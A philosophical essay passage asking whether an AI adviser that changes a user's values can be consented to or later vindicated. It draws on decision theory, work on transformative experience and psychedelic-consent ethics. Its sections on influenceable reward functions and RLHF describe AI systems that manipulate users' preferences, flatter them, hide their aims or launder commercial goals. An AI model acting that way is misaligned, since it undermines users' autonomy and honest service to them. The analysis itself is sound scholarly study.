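But practical identity supports some changes much better than others. In January, Karin was a daughter who put her family first. That gave her good reason to ask for help being more patient with her father, but no obvious reason to stop believing that he came first. Julia's choice might transform her, but she makes it for the sake of values she already has. McQueen's account does not easily explain how someone could have a reason to acquire a value they lack.

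### Learning to love music

The philosopher Agnes Callard thinks people rationally acquire new values all the time. According to a review of her book *Aspiration* in The Philosophers' Magazine, she thinks they work at changing throughout the process. She rejects the assumption that deliberation ends in a single decision to be changed, after which the change happens on its own.

Callard, following Samuel Scheffler, holds that valuing something involves believing it is valuable, responding to it emotionally, tending to see it as giving reasons to act, and sensing that all of this is warranted. Many people believe that opera is valuable but do not value it in this sense, because they feel nothing when they hear it and would not travel to hear it.

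Callard then distinguishes aspiration from what she calls self-cultivation, in which a person changes their habits to serve a value they already hold. She gave up vegetarianism while visiting relatives in Hungary because refusing their cooking conflicted with being a good guest, and she already valued hospitality. An aspirant works to acquire a value they do not yet fully grasp. Callard's example is Bill, who has never much liked classical music but takes a music appreciation class, listens to a piece every night before bed and buys a subscription to the symphony. He does not expect the music to relax him or make him look sophisticated, and these efforts take time and money from things he already cares about.

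Bill's reasons for taking the class are puzzling. If he already loved the music, he would not need the class, and if he saw nothing in it, he would have no reason to go. He could say he is taking it for the intrinsic value of music, but he does not yet appreciate that value. Callard (2016) argues in *Proleptic Reasons* that he has a proleptic reason, one that rests on a partial, anticipatory grasp of the value he is pursuing. He knows that his appreciation is defective and wants to improve it.

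A proleptic reason combines the value that Bill hopes to come to see with something that can move him as he is now, such as the teacher's approval or a bar of chocolate after the slow movement. In an interview excerpted in Leiter Reports' *Economist Tyler Cowen (George Mason) talks to philosopher Agnes Callard (Chicago)* (2018), Cowen asked Callard about her view that people can be rational while knowing that their reasons are not quite the right ones. Bill would not be aspiring if he came only for the chocolate, but he uses it to keep himself listening until the music can hold his attention.

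Many philosophers think that all reasons are internal, meaning that a person could reach them by reasoning well from their current desires. Callard denies that proleptic reasons are internal, because learning a new value is not a matter of satisfying the old ones. Her account also answers Paul's argument. Bill does not need to imagine a life of loving music before he starts, contrary to step 3, because a partial grasp is enough to begin with and he can improve it as he goes. Nor does he have to choose between two complete sets of preferences, contrary to step 4, because he works his way from one to the other.

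The process also doesn't begin with a formal decision. Another review of Callard's book, also titled *Aspiration*, describes a student named Gina who is already aspiring when she signs up for a music class, because she has glimpsed what the music has to offer and is dissatisfied with her own response to it. Callard thinks parenthood is often similar, because many people spend years thinking and learning about it before they try for a child.

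Wolfson (2024), in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, doubts that proleptic reasons are needed. He argues that if the music student partly grasps the music's value, that is enough to motivate her to learn more, just as people in love are drawn to someone they do not yet know well. He also objects that Callard's student seems to respect music without wanting to hear it. These objections count more against the claim that Callard has found a new kind of reason than against the claim that people can rationally acquire new values, since both philosophers think the learner starts with some grasp of the value.

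In January, Karin had no such glimpse of impartial concern. By June she felt some pull towards it, and may have been aspiring to it from then on. Her original request to become "morally better" could express a vaguer aspiration, but an adviser that made her more devoted to her family would have met that request equally well. Callard also assumes in her essay that the changes she discusses are for the better, so her account explains how Karin could rationally pursue impartial concern but leaves open whether she should.

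### What a teacher cannot do for the student

Callard distinguishes people who change themselves from people who undergo a change. Her test, which she takes from Joseph Raz, is whether they make the change in response to what they see as reasons for being that way. By this test, a man changes himself if he stops eating meat because he thinks it is wrong, but not if he stops because the shops have run out.

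Aspirants need mentors because they have only a weak grasp of the new value and cannot easily tell whether they are getting it right. But a mentor cannot appreciate the music for them. Callard rejects the idea that a university teacher should steer students towards a good the teacher has picked out, as a parent does with a small child. She also rejects treating students as customers who already know what they want. The best teacher she ever had would listen intently to her answer and then say "Another sentence," and Callard would panic before finding that she had one.

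This argument doesn't require the mentor to be human, so an AI adviser could help Karin in the same way. The persuading chatbot in the Hong Kong study differed from such a mentor because participants were not trying to learn to value anything, and the chatbot had chosen which way to move their ratings and hidden this from them. It did offer real considerations, though, and participants who changed a rating may well have been responding to reasons.

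The contrast is greater if the person does no work at all. Suppose a drug could give Bill a love of classical music overnight, and he agreed to take it. His consent might make it permissible to give him the drug, but it would not make the change his own work. He could still have a good reason to agree, such as pleasing a musical wife. Callard notes that someone may accept a job knowing it will make them cynical, if they judge that the good they can do outweighs the harm of becoming cynical. In both cases, the reason comes from values the person already has. But agreeing to take the drug would not teach Bill what is good about the music.

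On this view, Karin's agreement in January could show only that she had some reason to begin. The rationality of the change in her values depends much more on whether she argued back during the year, tried the new view against cases of her own, and would have stopped if the reasons had come to look bad.

### Could she change back?

A trial period looks like a sensible precaution. Karin could try the adviser for a year and return to her old outlook if she preferred it. Paul's 2014 book gives this some support, because on Paul's account people who have lived both ways know what both are like and can choose between them authentically.

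Bailey disagrees. She writes about sensibility, a person's emotional orientation to the world, which makes some things look charming and others dull or outrageous. As a child she adored Rococo art, but now she likes only symmetry and plain forms. When she looks at Fragonard's painting *The Swing*, she remembers finding it beautiful and some of how that felt. But she can no longer see it that way, because its frills now strike her as awful.

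She describes two kinds of loss. The first is that people may misremember what their earlier experiences were like, because they fill gaps in memory with their present attitudes. In studies by Linda Levine and colleagues, the more people's appraisals of an event had changed, the less accurately they remembered their original feelings about it. They misremembered how strong the feelings were, but rarely whether they were good or bad. The second is that people can remember a feeling accurately but no longer understand why it seemed fitting. This is worse if the feeling was a response to something of real value, since the person may still believe in that value but be unable to see it.

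In December, then, Karin might remember how loyal she felt in January but no longer understand why her father's need ever seemed more pressing than a stranger's. If the company offered to restore her old outlook, she would again be choosing a view whose appeal she could not see. But Bailey allows that people who move between very different communities sometimes keep a separate sensibility for each, so Karin might have kept more of her old outlook if she had spent more evenings with her brother.

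Bailey concludes that if Paul is right about what authentic choice requires, people fall short of that requirement far more often than Paul thought. Some readers will take this as a reason to relax it, since otherwise a man of fifty could not authentically decide to go back to the music he loved at twenty. Relaxing it would make Karin's choice to return authentic, but neither that nor cancelling the subscription would restore her sense of her father's special claim.

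## Should the earlier or the later self judge the change?

In January, Karin would have called the year's result a loss, but in December she calls it an improvement. If only one of these judgements counts, her other self has a complaint. Some philosophers think a person can treat her past and future selves like members of a family who disagree about where to spend a holiday. The family might count everyone's wishes and look for the option that does best overall.

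### Counting every self

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018; published as a book in 2019), Pettigrew describes struggling for over a decade with whether to adopt a child. He knew that parenthood might change how much he valued time with friends, and he did not know whether to decide by his current values or his future ones. His answer is to use both sets of values. In a blog post with the same title, he compares himself to a corporate entity made up of selves with different values.

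Pettigrew represents how strongly each self wants an outcome by a number, its utility. Each self *i* also has a weight *αᵢ*, and the weights add up to one. If self *i* gives an outcome the utility *Uᵢ*, the outcome is worth *α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + … + αₙUₙ*. The person then weights these totals by the outcomes' probabilities, which Pettigrew takes from the present self's beliefs alone. All selves want their beliefs to be true, so none can complain if the present self makes the best estimate it can. The selves have no such common aim in what they value, so a later self could complain about a decision that ignored its values.

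Suppose that in January Karin rates keeping her outlook at 8 and changing it at 3, while a changed Karin would rate them 4 and 9. If we leave out her past selves and give the January self a weight of *w* and the changed self 1 − *w*, keeping her outlook scores 8*w* + 4(1 − *w*) = 4 + 4*w*, and changing it scores 3*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 6*w*. Changing scores higher if *w* is below 1/2.

This calculation includes the changed self's rating of staying, even though that self would never exist if Karin stayed. Pettigrew counts only the selves that exist in each outcome. If Karin keeps her outlook, her future self will also rate staying at 8, so staying scores 8 whatever the weights are. Changing still scores 9 − 6*w*, which is higher than 8 only if *w* is below 1/6, so the changed self now needs more than five sixths of the weight for changing to score higher.

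The chance that the year will change her does not affect this threshold. If that chance is 60 percent, the year scores 0.6(9 − 6*w*) + 0.4 × 8, which again beats 8 only when *w* is below 1/6. This assumes the year has no other good or bad effects.

Pettigrew's main example is more favourable to change than Karin's, because the present self objects less and the later self gains more. Aneri can train as a police officer or become a conservation officer. She now rates police work at 3 and conservation at 5, because police work gives her so little say over what she does. But research on "socialised values" suggests that police training makes recruits value conformity more, and after training she would rate police work at 10. She should join the police if her present self gets less than 5/7 of the weight.

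### How much should a later self count?

Suppose every year of a life has the same weight and Karin expects to live another forty years. This year would then have a weight of 1/40, far below 1/6, so her later selves would in effect decide.

Pettigrew rejects the requirement that people weight their past, present and future selves equally, partly because of what he calls the Stoic Objection. Equal weights can make it rational for people to change their values to fit the world instead of improving the world, and he calls some results of this kind monstrous. Suppose an activist's past and present selves rate life under an oppressive government at 2 and the somewhat better life that protest would bring at 5. With equal weight on one past, one present and one future self, she should give up and learn to love the government if her future self would rate life under it above 11. A future rating of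 12, for example, gives an average of (2 + 2 + 12)/3, which is more than 5.

One remedy he mentions is to give no weight to selves whose values are impermissible. But this would not help with people who merely sell out, so he also proposes giving more weight to selves whose values are closer to the present self's. He bases this on the philosopher Derek Parfit's view that what matters between a person's present and later selves is how strongly they are connected, through things like shared memories and beliefs. Past selves can count too, particularly if the present self benefits from sacrifices they made.

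Pettigrew measures closeness only over outcomes that the decision could bring about. Still liking the same films as in January would therefore not give the December self more weight. The two selves differ on the rent and on what strangers are owed, so her values should get little weight. But the principle does not determine how little, and the answer to Karin's question depends on the exact figure.

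### Do the two scales match?

The calculation also assumes that a 9 from the changed Karin means as much as a 9 from Karin in January. Decision theorists usually measure utility with gambles. They might set a person's worst outcome at 0 and her best at 10. An outcome then scores 8 if she finds it exactly as good as an 80 percent chance of the best and a 20 percent chance of the worst. The numbers given to the two end points are arbitrary, as they are on the Celsius scale. Doubling the changed Karin's ratings, from 4 and 9 to 8 and 18, would describe the same preferences equally well, but it would raise the threshold for *w* from 1/6 to 2/3.

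A simple solution is to give every self's worst outcome 0 and its best outcome 1. Pettigrew objects with the case of Michael, who keeps imagining more horrible things that could happen. Each new horror becomes the 0 on his scale and raises the value of everything between it and the best outcome, so he would value a lemon ice cream more just because he had thought of a new torture. The economist John Harsanyi suggested comparing people's utilities by imagining being each of them in turn. Karin would then have to imagine the outlook that Paul thinks she cannot imagine.

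Pettigrew's own solution relies on comparing differences. After joining the police, Aneri might judge that her rating of police life had risen by exactly as much as the gap between her old ratings of police life with chocolate ice cream and with vanilla. Two such judgements would be enough to place her later ratings on her earlier scale. Someone who has held both outlooks could perhaps make them, but Karin needed the comparison in January, when she had held only one. In December she would have to rely on her memory of the old outlook, which Bailey gives reason to distrust, and she would be judging after a year of the adviser's influence.

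The rule's result also depends on how finely a person describes the outcomes. Pettigrew imagines adopting a girl called Sophie, who may turn out to be an introvert or an extrovert. His preference between the two changes as he learns more about her. If he describes the outcome as becoming Sophie's parent, adopting scores 2 and not adopting scores 1. If he treats the introverted and extroverted Sophie as separate outcomes, adopting scores 0, so he should not adopt. He responds that people should describe outcomes in enough detail to include everything that any of their past, present or possible future selves would care about. But a person facing a transformative experience may not know what her later self will care about.

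### Making the later self very satisfied

Doubling the changed Karin's numbers altered nothing about her, but a capable enough system might actually make people twice as pleased with what they had become. If the changed Karin rates her new life at *k*, changing comes out best whenever *w* is below (*k* − 8)/(*k* − 3). This threshold is 1/6 at *k* = 9, 2/3 at *k* = 18, and 95 percent at *k* = 103. The formula does not include the content of her new outlook, so an adviser could turn Karin into a miser or a zealot and the change would still come out best if she liked the result enough.

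A ceiling on the scale would help, because if no self can rate anything above 10, the threshold never exceeds 2/7. But a January self that counts for only one year in forty would still lose, and a ceiling brings back the problem with Michael.

Pettigrew's discount for distant values might help more. He applies it to Fernando, who wants to commit a tenth of his pension to charity but expects that at retirement he will prefer to leave the money to his children. The more extreme the retired Fernando's preferences are, the further they are from his present ones and the less weight they get. Pettigrew thinks the lower weight balances out the stronger preferences. In Karin's case, the changed self wins only if its weight exceeds 5/(*k* − 3), so the discount works if the weight falls at least that fast as *k* rises. If it falls more slowly, a satisfied enough later self will still win.

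The discount also does little against gradual change. Suppose each month's conversations make Karin's life half a point worse by her current standards and a full point better by the standards she will have a month later. Each month's Karin is close to the next month's, so the two get equal weight. The weighted average is a gain of a quarter of a point, so she should accept each month's change. After ten months, her January self would rate her life at 3 and her latest self would rate it at 18. She should have refused the same total change if the company had offered it all at once in January and the distance between the two selves had reduced the later one's weight below a third.

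Pettigrew accepts that it can be rational to choose a change because of how satisfied it will leave you. In his example, a laboratory offers him two pills, each with a dessert. Pill A makes him love lemon sorbet and love dark chocolate ice cream even more, and it comes with the sorbet. Pill B makes him hate both, the ice cream slightly less, and it comes with the ice cream. He thinks he should obviously take Pill A, although either pill would leave him preferring the ice cream. This seems right for desserts, where little matters beyond enjoyment. But Karin wanted to know what she owed other people, and she could be satisfied with an incorrect answer.

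A company would also have its own reasons for choosing the direction of the change. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term *preference laundering* for cases where a system appears to serve its users' wishes while gradually shifting them towards what is commercially or politically valuable. An adviser that made Karin delighted with an expensive subscription would score well on the formula and also make money for the company.

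### Being glad afterwards

The company could point out that Karin is glad, rather than weigh utilities. People often reason from future gladness. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, describes choosing between working on a philosophy paper and going to a film. She realised she would be glad the next day if she worked, and took this as a reason to work. But she thinks a fourteen-year-old who reasons the same way about having a baby is making a mistake. The girl is right that she would love the child and would not wish the child away, but she should still wait.

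Harman imagines a drug that makes people harm themselves badly while feeling glad that they took it. Their gladness is unreasonable, so it is not a good reason to take the drug. Harman considers the young mother's gladness perfectly reasonable, however, because she loves a particular child who would not exist if she had waited. But at fourteen she does not yet love that child, so she lacks the reason that makes her later preference reasonable.

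Harman uses such cases against a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. Under this principle, people who reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference later, when they will be no worse placed to judge, should have that preference now. A similar principle for beliefs is more plausible. If Karin knew that better evidence would convince her next month that a charity was wasteful, she should already distrust it. The standard for beliefs is truth at every age, but what it is reasonable to prefer can change with whom a person loves and who she has become.

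An example about the army is closer to Karin's case. Someone considering joining the reserves in peacetime does not mind being lazy and likes challenging authority. She expects service to make her tougher and more respectful of authority, and she expects that she would then value those traits. Harman thinks she cannot conclude from this that she should join, because her later approval would come from the traits she had acquired, and she might be just as glad to have stayed a civilian.

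A person may be gladder after making the worse choice, so comparing how glad she would be in each case does not show which choice is better. Harman describes Mary, who has four children and can barely afford to raise them. A fifth child would leave the whole family considerably worse off. If Mary has the baby, she will love it and find the thought of its not existing unbearable. If she doesn't, she will be only mildly pleased to have been prudent.

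Pettigrew instead thinks this kind of reasoning is always mistaken, because it compares how a later self would rate what happened with how that same self would rate the alternative. He would weigh how each later self would rate its own life, together with how the present self rates both lives. Harman thinks the reasoning is often good. Working on the paper was the better choice, which explains both why she should do it and why she would be glad she did. On her view, later gladness is evidence for a choice when the person is glad because the choice was better.

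Harman's condition also shows why approval is a poor substitute for consent. If an adviser can make people approve of whatever they become, Karin would have approved whether she had changed for the better or for the worse, so her approval is no evidence of which happened. Approval would be better evidence if the adviser had only supplied facts and arguments, and if users had often ended the year rejecting its outlook.

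Even good evidence that the change was an improvement would not turn the later self's approval into consent. A surgeon who operates on a competent patient without asking has wronged her, even if she is delighted afterwards. Her thanks may mean that she forgives him or will not sue, but he did not have her permission when he operated.

Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, considers the objection that we should not rely on parents' testimony because the same gladness that their own children exist could distort their advice.

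### Preferences that adapt to what is available

Philosophers call a preference adaptive when a person comes to favour what she has because she cannot get anything better, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Such a preference is suspect even if nobody set out to create it. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) points to feminist and critical race scholarship on how unequal power shapes what people want from work and care, or how willing they are to obey. On this view, a narrow role may itself make a woman content with it, so her contentment does not show that the role is good for her.

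An AI adviser could produce adaptive preferences while trying to comfort people. Suppose a badly paid cleaner talks to the adviser about money every night, and it gradually persuades him to value simplicity. He sleeps better and stops asking for a raise. By December he sincerely approves of the change, though his wages haven't changed.

But people can be too quick to call a preference adaptive. Many deaf adults are glad to be deaf, and Harman discusses Elizabeth Barnes's criticism of those who dismiss this as sour grapes. Harman agrees that preferring the life that made you who you are need not be misguided. But she denies that this preference shows that deafness is as good as hearing, and she argues, controversially, that parents should choose treatment for a deaf baby. We can therefore deny that a person's approval proves a change was good without accusing her of deceiving herself.

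Karin's case looks more like the deaf adult's than like sour grapes, since her options did not shrink during the year. Like the deaf adult's, her approval may be entirely reasonable for the person she now is, but it would still be weak evidence that the company should have changed her.

### What regret can show

If approval is so easy to produce, regret might seem a better guide. Sharma and colleagues used regret when counting users whose values had actually been affected.

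Harman distinguishes wishing, all things considered, that one had acted differently from recognising that something about the act was bad. Karin may be sorry about how she told her father, or miss the warmth she felt when paying his rent, without wishing to have her old outlook back, and only that wish would count against the change as a whole.

A person can regret a choice partly because it made her a better judge. Pettigrew describes Cheragh, who has been planning a novel for five years. Writing it would raise her literary standards so that the finished book no longer met them, and she would wish she had never bothered. If she did not write it, she would keep her old standards, believe the book would have been good and regret not writing it.

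Still, regret is usually stronger evidence about a change than the absence of regret. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 percent of people whose values change for the worse come to regret it, and 2 percent of those whose values change for the better. If a user regrets her change, the odds that it was for the worse become five times higher. If she doesn't, those odds fall by only about 8 percent, because 90 percent of the first group and 98 percent of the second have no regrets. An adviser that was very good at making people content would produce few regrets after any kind of change, so a low complaint rate would be weak evidence that the changes were good.

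Harman also considers the rule that people should do something if they would reasonably be glad of it after doing it and would reasonably regret not doing it if they didn't. None of her examples refutes this rule, and she leaves open whether it is true. The rule would not have supported Karin's year, because if she had never used the adviser, she would have stayed loyal to her father and seen nothing to regret.

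### When an AI can change the preferences it serves

Engineers face a version of the same question when they decide what to train a system to do. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) introduced a model that later formal work has used as a starting point. In it, Alice asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. The assistant has learned that soothing her worries about health will satisfy her more than nagging her, so it soothes them. She ends up truly satisfied with a diet that would have horrified her at the start.

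The standard model in this field is a Markov decision process. At each step, the AI takes an action, the world moves to a new state with some probability, and a fixed reward function scores the step. The AI looks for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that collects the most reward over a number of steps called the horizon. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, *θ*, which includes everything that affects how she evaluates things. Each *θ* has its own reward function *R_θ*, and the transition function *T*(*s′*, *θ′* | *s*, *θ*, *a*) gives the probability that action *a* will move the world from *s* to *s′* and the person from *θ* to *θ′*. They call this model a dynamic reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP.

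Carroll and colleagues count an AI as influencing someone if her reward functions develop differently from how they would have if the AI had done nothing. They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have. Developers then have to choose whose standards to use, and the paper compares eight choices.

| Objective | Whose standards score the AI | Main weakness |
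|---|---|---|
| Initial preferences | The person at the start | Can lock in early values, or lead to a life the later self hates |
| Current preferences | The person at each step | Can reward making people easier to please |
| Final preferences | The person at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Natural shifts | The person as she would have developed without the AI | Gives up on helping her improve beyond that path, and can still permit influence |
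| Current preferences, no influence | The person at each step, if the AI does not alter her development | Often leaves the AI nothing to do |
| Short-sighted | The person now, looking one step ahead | Permits influence that pays off at once, such as clickbait |
| Privileged preferences | One reward function that someone has picked as correct | Someone has to pick it |
| Improvement by all | Every reward function she could come to have | Often leaves the AI nothing to do |

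Their example of scoring by current preferences is Bob, whom an AI can expose to conspiracy theories. The first exposure scores −100 because Bob dislikes it, but it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so each later exposure scores +100. Three exposures total +100, and converting him gives a positive total at any horizon longer than two steps. Scoring by final preferences permits even more influence, because Bob's original dislike is never counted and a single step is enough for a positive total.

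Scoring the AI by Bob's initial preferences protects him if he starts out sceptical. But if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, then under this rule the AI should keep him one, and should draw him back if he ever gives up those beliefs. Nor does scoring by initial preferences guarantee that a person stays the same. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he was living it. An AI that served his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would rate every day of it at −10.

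What Karin's adviser should do depends on which objective it follows. By her initial preferences, it should leave her outlook alone, because she rates the unchanged life at 8 and the changed life at 3. By her final preferences, it should change her, because the changed Karin would rate her life at 9 and an unchanged Karin would rate hers at 8. By her current preferences, the answer depends on how long the change lasts. Suppose the first month of change scores 3 and every later month scores 9. Over *n* months the total is 3 + 9(*n* − 1), which is higher than the 8*n* she would get without the change once *n* is more than six. Pettigrew's rule gives the same result if every month has equal weight, because the first month's weight of 1/*n* is then below the threshold of 1/6.

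The length of the horizon therefore matters. Carroll and colleagues prove, for simple cases with two reward functions, that serving current preferences will favour an irreversible change once the horizon is long enough, provided the change would raise a person's average score by her later standards above anything possible without it. But shortening the horizon does not remove the problem, because clickbait works immediately and the loss of trust appears only later.

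The most cautious objective allows the AI to act only if the result scores at least as high as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. Among the policies that pass, the AI should pick one that no other can beat under one reward function without scoring lower under another. This protects Karin in January by letting her veto the change, but it also rules out much ordinary help. A more persuasive system can lead people to more outlooks, and each one adds a possible veto even if nobody ever adopts it. In Bob's case, the only policy that passes is doing nothing.

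The difficulty remains even when Carroll and colleagues assume that developers know all of a person's possible reward functions and how they change. They also show that changing the story behind an example can change people's intuitions while the mathematics stays the same. If the example involves a demanding course that a student hates at first and later loves, instead of conspiracy theories, the same −100 and +100 describe something many parents would pay for.

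### From the model to current systems

Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare finished replies and training favours the kind they prefer. Carroll and colleagues think this resembles serving people's final preferences, because people judge a reply after it has affected them. The method therefore rewards flattering people or withholding information from them if doing so wins them over.

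Sharma and colleagues tested part of this worry with a preference model, a program developers use in training to predict which replies people would favour. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write several replies to invented prompts and kept the one the preference model scored highest. The preference model sometimes scored replies that could undermine users' judgement above replies that would not, but it did not show the strong tendency to do so that raw user ratings would suggest. Training on people's immediate reactions may therefore not be enough to reduce such replies reliably.

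*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) criticises alignment methods for assuming that a person's moral preferences are stable, often on the basis of answers from a single session. A different answer a month later may be ordinary wavering, so anyone who wanted to count the later self's judgment would first need to measure the person's preferences repeatedly.

Kanwal and Tran focus on governing how preferences develop. They distinguish four layers, from short-term wants through practical goals and identity to values, all of which change over time and through interaction. They want changes in people's values to stay coherent, well informed and protected against manipulation, to give people more power over their lives, and to be endorsed by those people on reflection. They say in a July version of *Constructive Alignment* (2026) that modelling how preferences change does not fully determine what AI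 should be aligned with, because someone must still decide which of the changing preferences should count.

Reflective endorsement is an attractive test, but it must specify which self endorses the change. The adviser may have produced the endorsement of Karin's December self, while her January self would have to endorse an outlook that she rated at 3. People can have preferences about their own values before those values change. Pettigrew describes Giang, who values seriousness above everything but wishes he valued it slightly less, and who could spend more time with a friend who has the balance he admires. The DR-MDP cannot express such a wish directly, because its reward functions do not score moves from one reward function to another. Carroll and colleagues suggest that adding such scores might help to capture when influence respects a person's autonomy. This would help Giang more than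 Karin, because he knows how he wants to change and has a friend to show him what that looks like. Karin asked only to become better, and almost any outlook would seem better to her once she held it.

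## Can consent be informed when the outcome cannot be imagined?

If Karin's later approval cannot replace permission, her consent depends on what she understood in January. Medical ethicists have argued in detail about whether people in a similar position, patients considering psychedelic-assisted therapy, can understand enough to consent. In this therapy, a patient takes a drug such as psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms, under supervision and talks with therapists before and afterwards. Researchers have tested it mainly on depression, on anxiety in people with cancer, and on addiction. Some patients get better and also come away with different values.

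### A longer conversation before treatment

A psychiatrist can explain the main side effects of a common antidepressant in a few minutes. Smith and Sisti (2021), in *Ethics and ego dissolution*, argue that psilocybin needs a much longer conversation, because a list of side effects would leave out what may matter most to the patient. An atheist might come to believe in God after taking the drug, and before taking it he might regard that change as a loss. Even if warned, he might accept that other people feel they have met God on the drug but assume that he would never take such a meeting to be real.

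Smith and Sisti suggest wording for this conversation. The therapist tells the patient, "You may become more spiritual—whether or not you currently consider yourself spiritual." The therapist also warns that the patient may seem different to their family, that resisting the experience can make it worse, and that the drug may work partly by making people suggestible. The therapist then asks whether any of these changes would be difficult. Trials already hold preparatory sessions with participants, and Smith and Sisti would count these as part of the consent process.

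Telling patients about suggestibility might weaken the treatment. Smith and Sisti reply that doctors must not withhold information relevant to the patient's decision, and that if the benefit shrank, researchers would learn something about how the drug works.

They also consider the objection that patients cannot consent to an experience nobody can describe to them. They doubt that consent requires fully imagining the outcome. People validly agree to marry, move house or start a job without being able to do that, and patients consent to ordinary psychotherapy even though it may change their personality and worldview in ways they cannot fully appreciate beforehand.

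The comparison with psychotherapy fits badly with the contrast they draw earlier in the article between psilocybin and ordinary therapy. They say a therapy patient can see what the process is like and then decide whether to continue, while a single dose of psilocybin works too quickly for that.

### Permission and a choice that fits one's values

In *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy*, Jacobs (2023) distinguishes two functions of informed consent. The first, authorization, ensures that doctors do not treat people without permission. The second is to help patients decide whether a treatment is right for them, given their values.

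People can authorize something while understanding very little about it. Jacobs imagines a gambler who pays $20 to roll a die and will get a surprise if it lands on 1. The gambler does not know how many sides the die has or what the surprise is. The bet may be foolish, but the gambler has agreed to it. The standard is higher in medicine, where ethicists question, for example, the consent of a trial volunteer who thinks the trial exists for her own medical benefit. Jacobs thinks that patients who have had the longer conversation, and perhaps talked to former patients, usually understand enough to meet the medical standard for authorization.

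Jacobs does not think patients considering psilocybin can choose in line with their values. Normally a doctor can help by supplying facts. For example, if a woman badly wants children, the doctor should make sure she knows that a treatment is likely to leave her infertile. Informed consent does not require a patient to follow her values. A patient who believes abortion is wrong can still give informed consent to one, as long as she understands how it bears on that belief. But Jacobs argues that a patient considering psilocybin cannot understand how the outcome bears on her values, because she does not know what it will be like or which values she will have afterwards.

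His example is a trial of psilocybin for people who wanted to stop smoking. They smoked 18 cigarettes a day on average and had tried to quit seven times. Afterwards, those who succeeded often described quitting as one of the least important effects of the study. This is good evidence that they had not known what they were agreeing to, but weaker evidence that the choice went against their values, since they wanted to quit and did.

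Jacobs also rejects the comparison with marriage. Spouses take a chance on each other, but a doctor knows far more than a vulnerable patient and owes that patient a duty of care. People may therefore need to understand more to consent to treatment than to marry. He grants that psychotherapy is slow and that patients can stop, but he doubts that they can give fully informed consent even to psychoanalysis. He quotes Saks and Golshan, who compare it to a religious conversion. A person may expect to go back if the new life does not suit them, but it is "too late to go back" once the conversion has removed their wish to do so.

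Jacobs thinks doctors can still offer the therapy on the patient's authorization if they are honest about the limits of that authorization. They do not wrong patients by failing to obtain informed consent, he argues, because nobody could obtain it. He would tell patients that they are making a leap of faith, that the treatment could be one of the most meaningful experiences of their lives, and that it does not always go well. In an early pooled analysis he cites, 18 percent of participants in psilocybin studies said their values had changed for the better and 5 percent said they had changed for the worse. He prefers a term such as "reflective commitment" to "informed consent".

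On this account, Karin could have authorized her year if the company had warned her properly, even though she could not have known from any warning whether the year would be right for her.

### Knowing what one wants to leave behind

In *Giving Consent to the Ineffable*, Villiger (2024) agrees with Jacobs that the comparisons with marriage and psychotherapy fail, but thinks patients can often give informed consent anyway.

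Most of the comparisons involve what Carel and Kidd call cumulative transformative experiences. A person in a new relationship or in ordinary therapy can reconsider after each stage and stop if they dislike where it is going, and a person who moves to a new city can move back. One psychedelic session can change someone before they can reconsider or stop, and therapists advise patients not to fight the experience while it lasts. The experience is also much stranger than the other examples, because nothing in ordinary life resembles the feeling that one's self has dissolved, whereas earlier friendships give some idea of what a new relationship will be like.

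Becoming a parent is a closer comparison, since it is also irreversible. Villiger does not rely on it, partly because people can anticipate parts of parenthood from babysitting or sleepless nights, and partly because a doctor has duties that a partner does not. He also thinks it is fair to ask whether people can give valid consent to becoming parents.

His own argument starts from the patient's present condition. He compares a severely depressed patient with the blind man in Paul's example, a saxophonist who loves the life he has built around sound and touch and could lose it by gaining sight. The depressed patient wants to escape the way the world looks to her, and she needs a personal transformation to do so. For her, the transformation is how the treatment works rather than a side effect. She knows this about herself without imagining what taking the drug would be like.

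Villiger borrows part of this reasoning from Rachel McKinnon's work on gender transition. McKinnon argues that many trans people know from experience that they will almost certainly be unhappy if they do not transition. They can therefore rationally choose to transition without knowing how likely it is to make them happy, because it can hardly make things worse and might make them much better.

Psychedelic therapy could make a patient worse, so Villiger adds evidence about how often it helps or harms people, and by how much. In a meta-analysis he cites, 57 percent of patients responded to treatment and 45 percent went into remission. At each of two research centres, 0.9 percent of participants had negative symptoms after the sessions. Treatment has a positive expected value if the chance of getting better multiplied by the size of the benefit is greater than the chance of getting worse multiplied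 by the size of the harm. If those chances are 57 percent and 0.9 percent, a patient should refuse only if getting worse would be more than about 63 times as bad as getting better would be good.

These figures come from different studies and probably make the treatment look better than it is. Some patients would have improved without the drug, and Jacobs mentions a trial in which three participants showed suicidal behaviour. The figures also compare treatment with doing nothing, whereas Jacobs cites a trial that found no significant difference in antidepressant effect between psychedelic therapy and standard treatment. A patient who wants to escape depression has a reason to try anything that works. But choosing psilocybin over an ordinary antidepressant means accepting a larger change in who she is, and her wish to escape depression does not settle whether she should accept that change.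 Villiger's argument is more convincing for patients who have already tried the alternatives.

His evidence is also mostly about symptoms, so an atheist who recovered from depression and became devout would count as a success even if he would have hated the idea of becoming devout beforehand. Patients can judge their recovery by their earlier standards, but the rest of the change may look good only by their later ones.

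Villiger limits his conclusion to similarly controlled settings and to the kinds of patient who took part in the trials, which excluded people with psychotic or bipolar disorders. He doubts that it covers most smokers. If quitting mattered so little to them afterwards, smoking had probably not made their lives very bad, and they had not understood what the treatment would mean for them. He thinks they should try other ways of quitting first.

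Brent Kious, Andrew Peterson and Amy McGuire (2024) dispute the premise, shared by Jacobs and Villiger, that psychedelic experience poses a special problem for disclosure. They deny that the experience is uniquely transformative and defend a practical view of consent, on which a patient can consent to it even though it differs greatly from most medical treatment. If they are right, Karin's consent needs no special theory either, but she would still need to know what her adviser was likely to do.

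### Do friends and family see the change?

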